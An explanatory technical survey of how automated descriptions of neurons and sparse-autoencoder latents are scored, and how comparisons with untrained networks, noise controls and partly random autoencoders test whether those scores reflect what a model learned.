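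Paulo and Belrose scored how well each description predicts a latent's activity, not how similar two descriptions are, so their experiment provides no reference value for text similarity. A tester has to measure two values for the explainer being tested. The upper value is the similarity between descriptions of the same neuron or activation from two explainers trained with different seeds, or from two runs if the explainer is a fixed language model. The lower value is the similarity between descriptions of unrelated neurons, which may be well above zero because machine-written descriptions tend to share phrasing. If the two values are close, the measure can't detect a change in meaning, and a null model's descriptions will seem similar whatever they describe.

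## Automated descriptions of neurons in untrained networks, from 2017

A high score for a written description shows that it fits the neuron, but only a comparison with an untrained network can show whether training played a part. Researchers usually produce and score descriptions in three steps. First, they run the network on many images or texts and record one neuron's activation on each. Next, a program or a language model receives inputs that activate the neuron strongly and proposes a description. Finally, a scorer uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on other inputs, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

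The choice of examples affects the description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), with the active tokens marked. For one latent of a sparse autoencoder, the snippets with the strongest activations produced a description of buffers that separate or protect things. Snippets from the whole range of activations produced a broader description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". The broader description was 93% accurate at distinguishing texts that activate the latent from texts that don't, compared with 74% for the narrower one.

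### How the scores work

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used human labels instead of a language model. Their image collection has labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit of a convolutional layer, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions. They then enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold. The score for a concept is the intersection over union,

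IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where M is the marked region, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. If the marked regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/340 ≈ 0.18. The unit takes the label of its best concept and counts as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The score of a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

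*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 and introduced simulation scoring. Given only the description, a language model predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. For example, real activations of (0, 8, 0, 0) and predictions of (0, 10, 0, 2) give a score of 0.98. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually calculate the score on a "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the most strongly activating texts with random ones.

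Paulo and colleagues proposed two scores that treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier and cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. In detection, the scorer receives whole texts and predicts which of them activate the neuron. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. The two scores can differ because a description can do well on fuzzing by naming the right kind of token, even if it misses the context. The description of one latent that responds to certain linking verbs scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

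Paulo and colleagues report accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so guessing gives about 0.5. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the fraction of pairs of one active and one inactive text in which the scorer rates the active text higher, with ties counting half. If the scorer rates two active texts 0.9 and 0.6 and two inactive texts 0.7 and 0.2, the active text is rated higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings give 0.5 on average.

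*CoSy* (2024) scores descriptions of neurons in vision networks by having an image generator draw the described concept. Its AUROC is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a random natural image, as *LINE* (2026) explains. CoSy's random baseline randomizes the descriptions but keeps the trained network. For 50 output neurons, whose meaning is known from the class labels, the true descriptions scored high and random ones scored low. This shows that the score depends on the description, but it doesn't show whether an untrained network would score low.

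### A neuron that responds to one word

A random network can have neurons with correct and simple descriptions. Suppose an untrained language model represents four words by the random vectors "file" (2, 1), "the" (−1, 0.5), "run" (0.3, −1.5) and "cat" (−0.5, −1). A neuron with random weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1 computes 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 for "file". The result is negative for the other three words, so a ReLU outputs 0. The description "fires on the word 'file'" is true, and it scores perfectly under simulation, detection or fuzzing. The score may drop slightly below 1 if later layers mix in some context. But the network has learned nothing about files, and another random draw of the weights could have produced a neuron that fires on "cat".

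A neuron in a trained network might respond to "file" only in legal contexts, as in "file a lawsuit". If the word occurs in 1,000 of a million texts and the neuron is active in 250 of those, the description "fires on the word 'file'" is too broad. Its detection accuracy is still almost 1, as for the random neuron, because all the active texts contain the word, while on average only about 0.075 of 100 random inactive texts would. Paulo and colleagues recognize that random inactive texts can't show whether a latent responds to a token everywhere or only in a certain context. If the inactive texts all contained "file", the scorer would wrongly accept every one and its accuracy would fall to 0.5.

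Another safeguard is to compare the neuron with a table that assigns each token a fixed activation. If the table predicts the neuron's activations well, the token's identity is enough to explain them. Bills and colleagues included token baselines of this kind in their project, and comparing neurons with these baselines helped them find less trivial neurons, such as ones for similes. The comparison can't show that a word-specific neuron is unlearned, though, because trained networks may also have useful neurons for single words.

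### Altering the labels to test the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to evaluate neuron explanations, using tests modeled on the 2018 saliency checks. They left the network unchanged and altered the concept labels, which mark the inputs that contain the described concept. A good score should fall when correct labels are made wrong.

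Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets. The six example pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Recall, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron, is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". IoU is 1 only for "pet", compared with 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog".

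The Missing Labels Test deletes about half of the concept's positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too general. Oikarinen and colleagues count the share of neurons whose score drops by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if it drops for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept exactly. The table gives the shares for real neurons, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

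| Score | Drops after deleting labels | Drops after adding labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUROC, concept predicts activity | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| AUROC, activity predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
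| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Of the 18 scores, five passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 1,000 texts in a million that contain its concept, and the tester adds 1,000 false labels. About 0.1% of the inactive texts then have the wrong label, so the AUROC falls by only about 0.0005, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of the inputs, every score except recall registered the extra labels.

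These results affect all the language-model scores described above. Detection on equal numbers of active and inactive texts amounts to balanced accuracy, which is biased towards descriptions that are too general. Top-and-random sampling gives simulation the same bias. EleutherAI had similarly noted that a simulation scorer could mark "stop" as active in every context and still get a high correlation. CoSy's AUROC instead measures how well the neuron's activity predicts the concept, and it favours descriptions that are too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to image generation, which labels only the generated images and leaves other examples of the concept unlabelled.

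A second experiment used neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, to measure how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, the correlation score reached 0.88 on a uniform sample but only 0.66 on a top-and-random sample.

Better scores don't solve the problem of the random neuron. The description "fires on the word 'file'" has an IoU of 250/1,000 = 0.25 for the neuron that responds to "file" in legal contexts, which correctly indicates that the description is too broad. But the same description has an IoU of 1 for the random neuron, which responds to every "file". Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

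### Evidence from Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random weights, but they do not discuss the result in their text. Their snapshots of a network during training are more informative. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, so these detectors depend on training. An untrained network may still have colour or texture detectors, since random filters can respond to such simple properties.

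The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to solve image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

In the same study, Bau and colleagues also used a different null model, which keeps everything the network learned but mixes up its units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random combination of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can compute the same outputs as before, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. For this network, the result is strong evidence against an earlier claim that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations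 of units. It also shows that the count measures how well concepts line up with single units rather than how much the layer has learned.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a clear drop in detectors in both. When they retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, accuracy was almost the same (51.7% and 51.9%), so the rotation had removed detectors without removing useful information. They also followed single units through training. One already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446, while two others detected roads before they settled on cars and airplanes. Comparing only the untrained and finished networks would miss such changes in a unit's label.

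### Language-model neurons and raw dimensions

GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons mostly scored poorly even though GPT-2 was trained. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It gives no scores for an untrained GPT-2. It says even high-scoring descriptions may fail on unusual texts because they only describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions more strictly and found high error rates even for the most confident ones. It also found that changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the described concepts.

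Bills and colleagues also searched for higher-scoring directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started from a random direction and alternated between describing it and adjusting it to raise its score. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The same search might also find describable directions in a random network, such as ones that respond to a single word, so the improvement can't be credited to what GPT-2 learned without running the search on an untrained GPT-2.

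Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that a comparison based on ordinary neurons could show only a small difference between trained and untrained networks. They kept only the most active neurons at each token, because sparser activity is easier to describe. With 32 neurons per token, the median detection score was 0.59 for the trained Gemma 2 9B and 0.53 for the trained Llama 3.1 8B. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.51. An untrained Llama could hardly score much lower than the trained one, so similar scores would be weak evidence about the effect of training.

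Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested the individual dimensions of untrained language models directly. Their concepts are lists of up to 50 tokens, such as animals or emotions, rather than written descriptions. They feed each token to the model on its own and record only whether each dimension of the activation is positive or negative. If a dimension is positive for a share p₊ of the concept's tokens and a share p₋ of all other tokens, its score is

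(1 + |p₊ − p₋|) / 2

so shares of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.8. Each concept gets the score of its best dimension and counts as detectable if that score is at least 0.75. The control repeats the whole procedure on models of the same architecture with random weights, which makes it a refit test that compares scores.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Detectable with random weights |
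|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A search without preset concepts found nothing in the random Qwen and Gemma models. In Mistral, one of 200 attempts succeeded, but the group it found included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo", which share no evident meaning. But when Nalagatla and colleagues plotted all dimensions across the layers, they saw an expanding lattice in both trained and random models. They concluded that training changes the lattice's internal structure but doesn't create the lattice.

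The random scores exceed 0.5 mainly because each is the highest among thousands of dimensions. For 50 tokens and a dimension that is positive half the time, p₊ has a standard deviation of about 0.07 by chance, and the score has half that. The largest deviation among Qwen's 2,560 dimensions should be about 3.6 standard deviations, which gives a score of about 0.63. Nalagatla and colleagues measured similar chance levels, 0.63 to 0.65, using random lists of tokens on the trained models. They attribute the remaining signal in the random models to similarities between the input vectors of related words, but related words have no such similarity in a fully random model. Mistral's higher score may instead come from its smaller vocabulary. If fewer of a concept's words are single tokens, the concept's token list is shorter and chance deviations are larger.

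The control used one random seed. Its scores for the trained models are lower than those in the main experiment (0.85 to 0.88), so the two set-ups must have differed. Still, the gap between trained and random models is large enough to show that these many-word concepts depend on training.

This result is compatible with the finding that sparse autoencoders give clean-looking latents even on untrained models, although Nalagatla and colleagues contrast the two. A random network gives "dog" and "cat" unrelated vectors, so no dimension should respond to animals in general. It also gives "file" its own vector, which some direction can pick out, but their test counts only responses to groups of words. With a realistic vocabulary, most random neurons would respond to a long list of unrelated words that no short description can cover, whereas a sparse autoencoder can search for directions that respond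 to only one word.

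## Sparse autoencoders trained on random language models, from 2023

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so it can include directions that respond to a single word. Its latents may therefore have simple, accurate descriptions even if the studied model has learned nothing. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training autoencoders on random language models.

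### How a sparse autoencoder finds its latents

The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x with d dimensions into F latent values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those values. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two vectors b. The function σ is often a ReLU, which prevents negative latent values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is that latent's strength in the current activation. The expansion factor is the ratio F/d.

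The usual loss for a ReLU autoencoder is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent values, so every active latent increases the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

A TopK autoencoder controls sparsity directly by keeping the k largest latent values and setting the others to zero. If the encoder computes (3, 0.2, 1.5, −1) and k is 2, the latent values become (3, 0, 1.5, 0). If the first latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the third has the direction (0, 1), the reconstruction is 3 · (0.8, 0.6) + 1.5 · (0, 1) = (2.4, 3.3). For the activation (2.5, 3.2), the squared error is 0.02. A TopK autoencoder needs no sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies one to a network trained on recordings of neurons and minimizes only the reconstruction error.

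Neither loss depends on where the activations came from or on what the studied model does with them. The autoencoder will do well on any set of vectors if it can build each one from a few directions.

### Single tokens and chess positions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, the autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. To find out how much of this result came from regularities in the text rather than from the model, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same transformer with random weights.

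Many of the random model's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues found no interpretation of these that made much sense. The random model's latents also had lower interpretability scores than the trained model's. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

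In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated sparse autoencoders without having to judge descriptions of their latents. They studied language models trained on records of board games, including chess. A program can compute the position after every move, so the researchers knew what a model of the game should represent. They looked for latents that predict facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Autoencoders fitted to the trained language models did far better than those fitted to random ones.

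This difference is expected because the board position depends on all the moves so far and the rules of the game, and random weights would combine these correctly only by chance. A random network's activations can still encode the current token, but that is only a small part of the game record. Protein language models suit the same kind of test because databases list the binding sites and other features that biologists have identified in many proteins.

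### Random versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues extended the comparison to models with many layers. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream at each token position is a vector to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the versions of each model they compared. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.

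| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
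| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

The noise control keeps the learned weights but gives the same word a different vector at every occurrence. No latent can then respond consistently to a word, so Heap and colleagues expected the latents' descriptions to score at chance. The control shows what scores descriptions get when the activations contain no usable information about the text.

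Training changes the scale of the weights, and the re-randomized versions keep the trained scale. They resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, especially in the total size of the latent values in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights is responsible. If so, a test that uses the initial weights as the null model measures the effect of the changed scale together with the effect of what the model learned.

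Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 64, each trained on 100 million tokens of web text. They then drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, described each latent and scored the description by fuzzing, which means judging whether marked tokens fit it. All of these comparisons vary the studied model, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders with their own random baselines.

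### Scores for trained and random models

In models of every size, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and random versions were much closer to each other than to that of the noise control, which scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. Detection, in which the scorer judges whole texts, gave similar results. So did autoencoders trained on a billion tokens and autoencoders with other expansion factors and values of k.

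The scores are noisy, so a small difference between two autoencoders could be chance. Chanin scored a single autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds, using the standard benchmark SAEBench. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The threshold for Heap and colleagues' experiment is probably higher. They print scores for individual latents from the trained Pythia 6.9B, and these have a standard deviation of about 0.1. An average over 100 latents therefore has a standard error of about 0.01, and a gap of less than about 0.03 between two autoencoders could be chance. The test can rule out only a large difference at a given layer.

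Explained variance also did not clearly distinguish the trained model from the random ones, though it was often far lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues think this is because Gaussian noise has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so the autoencoder has nothing to exploit.

Another common measure tests how well the studied model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. It compares the resulting increase in cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3, which rises to 3.4 with the reconstruction and to 11 with zeros. The increase from the reconstruction is then 0.4/8 = 5% of the increase from zeros.

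This measure means little for a random model because the model predicts badly whatever its activations are. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8. A random model might have a loss of 11.0 with its own activations, 10.9 with the reconstructed ones and 10.8 with zeros in their place. The measure would then be (−0.1)/(−0.2) = 50%, but both replacements improve the predictions only slightly and by accident. Heap and colleagues report the measure for every version but say that it makes sense only for the trained one.

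The gap in AUROC between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, and the scores rose for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger autoencoders are more specific and therefore easier to describe. With an expansion factor of 64, the dictionary grows from 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia to 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have enough latents for one per token. A latent that responds to a single token can score nearly 1 whether or not the model is trained, so the scores of trained and random models have little room to differ.

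One of their checks raises doubts about this explanation. On Pythia 1B, they trained an autoencoder with an expansion factor of only 2, which gives 4,096 latents instead of 131,072. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar. They also reduced k to 4, so fewer latents were active at once. This may have made each latent easier to describe, which could have offset the effect of the smaller dictionary. Whatever the reason, an autoencoder can lose much of the information in the activations without a drop in this score.

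### What the latents respond to

Heap and colleagues suspected that similar scores hid different kinds of latent, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. They take the texts that activate a latent most strongly and add up its activation on each distinct token. If token t accounts for a share pₜ of the total, the token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. With base-2 logarithms, a latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3, and one whose activation is split among three tokens in shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.92.

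Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. Bricken and colleagues' observation about single tokens therefore extends to much larger models, including their later layers.

Entropy alone can't identify learned latents, because it measures only how activations are spread over tokens. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to arbitrary tokens. Entropy is informative when combined with the score. The table shows the fuzzing AUROC for two randomly chosen latents per layer from Pythia 6.9B, with token entropy in brackets.

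| Layer | Trained | Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 (0.01), 0.97 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.22), 0.93 (0.11) | 0.50 (0.56), 0.50 (0.56) |
| 4 | 0.99 (0.10), 0.84 (0.23) | 0.62 (0.35), 0.95 (0.07) | 0.46 (0.57), 0.57 (0.61) |
| 8 | 0.80 (0.10), 0.96 (0.06) | 0.83 (0.12), 0.66 (0.37) | 0.53 (0.58), 0.53 (0.48) |
| 12 | 0.84 (0.44), 0.97 (0.16) | 0.92 (0.03), 0.93 (0.03) | 0.48 (0.52), 0.53 (0.65) |
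| 16 | 0.96 (0.41), 0.87 (0.54) | 0.97 (0.00), 0.67 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.58), 0.49 (0.55) |

In the random model, the high-scoring latents have low entropy. The trained model has latents like these too, but from layer 12 it also has some high-scoring latents with high entropy. Ten latents per version are too few to establish this, but Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted all the latents they had scored in several layers of this model. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

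The example texts show why an average score misses the difference between latents from the trained and random models. One latent in layer 16 of the trained model is described as responding to numbers used as identifiers or reference values in formal documents. The texts that activate it are street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, so it probably responds to numbers in European addresses. Recognizing an address requires the words around the number, which makes this latent much more interesting than its description suggests. But the description scored 0.957, about the same as the description of a random-model latent that responds to the word "record" (0.969).

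A poor description can also lower the score of a latent that depends on learned content. One latent in layer 28 of the trained model responds to parts of the name "Procter & Gamble", but its description mentions only fragments of words and scored 0.713. Scores for the trained model fell in the later layers, where the latents are more complex, while a latent for a single word is easy to describe in any layer. The trained model's average score can therefore fall toward the random model's in the layers where their latents differ most.

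### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why an autoencoder can find sparse latents in a random network. The input text may already have a sparse structure that the random weights preserve, or the weights may create one.

Their toy model begins with superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. This works if only a few features are active at a time. Let z be a list of mostly zero feature values and let the columns of D be the features' directions. The activation is then x = Dz plus a little noise. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

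Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same features are active to the same degree, but their directions are now WD. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and W has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The new directions are (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1.4, 0.2). An autoencoder trained on the new activations can find these directions as easily as the old ones, even though W is untrained.

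A language model's input is extremely sparse, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. The residual stream helps preserve information about the token because each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. Latents for single tokens don't require learned embeddings. They also appeared in the version with random embeddings, since each token kept the same vector throughout.

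Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which the equation doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues passed 10,000 samples with three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network with ReLUs. In a plot, both the inputs and the outputs lay mostly along a few arms, one for each feature direction. Fewer outputs than inputs lay between the arms, so the random network seemed to have made the data sparser.

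Heap and colleagues then ran a larger experiment using 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Autoencoders trained on the inputs recovered the true directions almost perfectly within a certain range of λ. The true directions of the outputs are unknown, so the researchers measured how sparse the latent values could be at a given explained variance. As a control, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

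The autoencoder could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through the random network. The network gave its outputs a fairly sparse structure even when its input was noise, which supports the second explanation. Pretrained word vectors were only somewhat sparser than noise at first, and they also became sparser after passing through the network.

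Heap and colleagues leave open whether the results for random transformers come more from sparse structure already in the input or from sparse structure that the network makes from noise. Structure in the input better explains the interpretability scores, because a description can predict a latent's activity only if that activity is regularly connected with the text, and structure made from noise has no such connection. Structure made from noise may help to explain the high explained variance, which does not depend on the text. The noise control doesn't settle the question, because its activations passed through learned weights rather than random ones.

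### The geometry of the dictionaries

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared only the decoder directions, each scaled to length 1, and found a difference between trained and random models without using descriptions or activations. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't make them all perpendicular, so a linear readout of one latent's strength also picks up some signal from the others, called cross-talk.

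The least possible cross-talk for latent i depends on its leverage. If φᵢ is its direction and Φ is the matrix with all the directions as columns, the leverage is

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

Leverage is high for a direction that few other latents share and low for one in a crowded region. With the best linear formula for latent i, the squared cross-talk from all the other latents adds up to 1/hᵢ − 1. The leverages of all F latents always add up to d, and the total cross-talk is smallest when they are all equal. Borobia and colleagues divide the dictionary's total by this minimum:

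R = d / (F(F − d)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − F)

If three latents have directions 120° apart in a plane, each has a leverage of 2/3, so R = (2/3)(4.5 − 3) = 1. If two of them instead share the direction (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1), the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R = (2/3)(5 − 3) ≈ 1.33.

Random directions have an R near 1 because they spread out evenly, so a value near 1 doesn't show that a dictionary is good. A dictionary that contains several identical copies of a set of perpendicular directions also has an R near 1. Earlier work had taken values near the minimum as evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues instead found that 40 published decoder matrices all had a higher R than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The highest value was 1.2018.

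Fitting an autoencoder might produce uneven directions regardless of the model being studied. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of dictionaries that EleutherAI had released for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. One set came from the trained model and the other from a randomly initialized copy. Both sets used the same data, training recipe and ten layers.

| Source of the directions | R |
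|---|---|
| Random directions, no autoencoder | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders on the random SmolLM2 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Autoencoders on the trained SmolLM2 | at least 1.0105 |

The trained model had a higher value than the random copy in all ten layers. Its values also varied with depth, while the random copy's were nearly constant. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the higher values reflect what the model learned rather than the fitting of an autoencoder.

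The dictionaries from the random copy don't quite return to the level of random directions. Fitting an autoencoder to a random model produces an excess of up to 0.65%, while the smallest excess for the trained model is 1.05%. The values being compared also have to come from matched models. The lowest value among the published matrices was 1.0055, which lies within the range for the random SmolLM2, so R can't show whether a single dictionary came from a trained model.

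Dead latents could explain part of the difference. A latent that never becomes active still has a direction in the decoder, and Borobia and colleagues point out that this direction affects the leverage of every other latent. If the autoencoders for the trained and the random model had different numbers of dead latents, R could differ for that reason alone. Counting dead latents requires activations, which the analysis did not use. The comparison also uses only one pair of models, and ten layers of one model are not independent tests. Still, it detects a difference in the dictionary as a whole, whereas interpretability scores depend on a sample of latents and on the quality of their descriptions.

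### Whether the latents are true of a random network

One could still argue that the autoencoder is working properly. A random network does compute something, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, and the autoencoder's latents may describe that computation correctly.

Several of the results support this reply. In the toy data, the autoencoder recovered features that were present. In the noise control, it found nothing anyone could describe, so the method doesn't produce interpretable latents from every input. The activations of a random transformer contain the identity of the current token. The latent for "record" is active when the token is "record" and almost never otherwise, so it gives correct information about the random network.

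The descriptions are less reliable than the latents. One latent in layer 12 of the random Pythia 6.9B responds to the word "hand". Its description refers to parts of the body or objects held in the hand, although three of the five example texts contain the phrase "on the other hand". The random network can't represent body parts as a category, so the language model that wrote the description added that meaning. The description still scored 0.917, because a scorer given a description about hands will accept a marked "hand" and reject most other words. The examples for another latent in the same layer all contain "unted", as in "undaunted" and "haunted", but its description is that it responds to "ol", which scored 0.926. The latent may respond to "ol" in texts that Heap and colleagues don't print, but the description is wrong about the examples where the latent is most active.

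The reply also applies only to what the activations represent. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to find out how a model arrives at its output, and a random model's output is no better than guessing. Like an accurate probe, a latent for "record" shows only that the word can still be recovered in layer 16, not that any later layer uses it.

Accepting the reply therefore makes it harder to attribute a trained model's simple latents to training. In layer 4 of the trained Pythia 6.9B, one latent responds to the word "black", and its description scored 0.993. The random version has a latent for "small" in layer 12 and could just as easily have one for "black". The latent for European addresses is more likely to have been learned, because it depends on context.

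A tester could check such cases individually by matching latents across the two models by their activity. If "black" had a counterpart in the random model and the addresses did not, that would be evidence about these particular latents, which comparing average scores can't provide. The tester would need to train several autoencoders with different seeds on the random model, since a single one might lack the counterpart by chance.

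## Sparse autoencoders with random parts of their own, 2026

Tests on random language models show whether an autoencoder's scores depend on what the studied model learned, but not whether they depend on what the autoencoder learned. To test the latter, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the studied model fully trained and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). If such an autoencoder scores as well as an ordinary one, the score is no evidence that training found the right latents.

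The earlier tests were also open to the objection that an autoencoder fitted to a random network may describe that network correctly. This design avoids the objection because the studied model is trained, and the autoencoder's random weights were chosen before it received any of the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes similarly left the studied model unchanged, but they randomized the labels rather than the explainer's weights.

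Researchers have compared latents with random directions almost since they began using sparse autoencoders on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) compared latents with random directions and with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The latents got higher interpretability scores, although their advantage shrank in the later layers. Korznikov and colleagues use a much stronger random baseline because they train the rest of the autoencoder around the random part, whereas the earlier comparison trained nothing around its random directions.

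### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in 100 dimensions and computed each activation as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, a positive number usually near 1. On average, 20 features were active at once. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction was above 0.8.

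The test covered TopK and three other architectures. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered nearly all of them. In a second version, some features were far more frequent than others, as seems to be true in real models. JumpReLU recovered 225 features (7%) and BatchTopK 297 (9%), with 71% of the variance explained. TopK recovered 43%.

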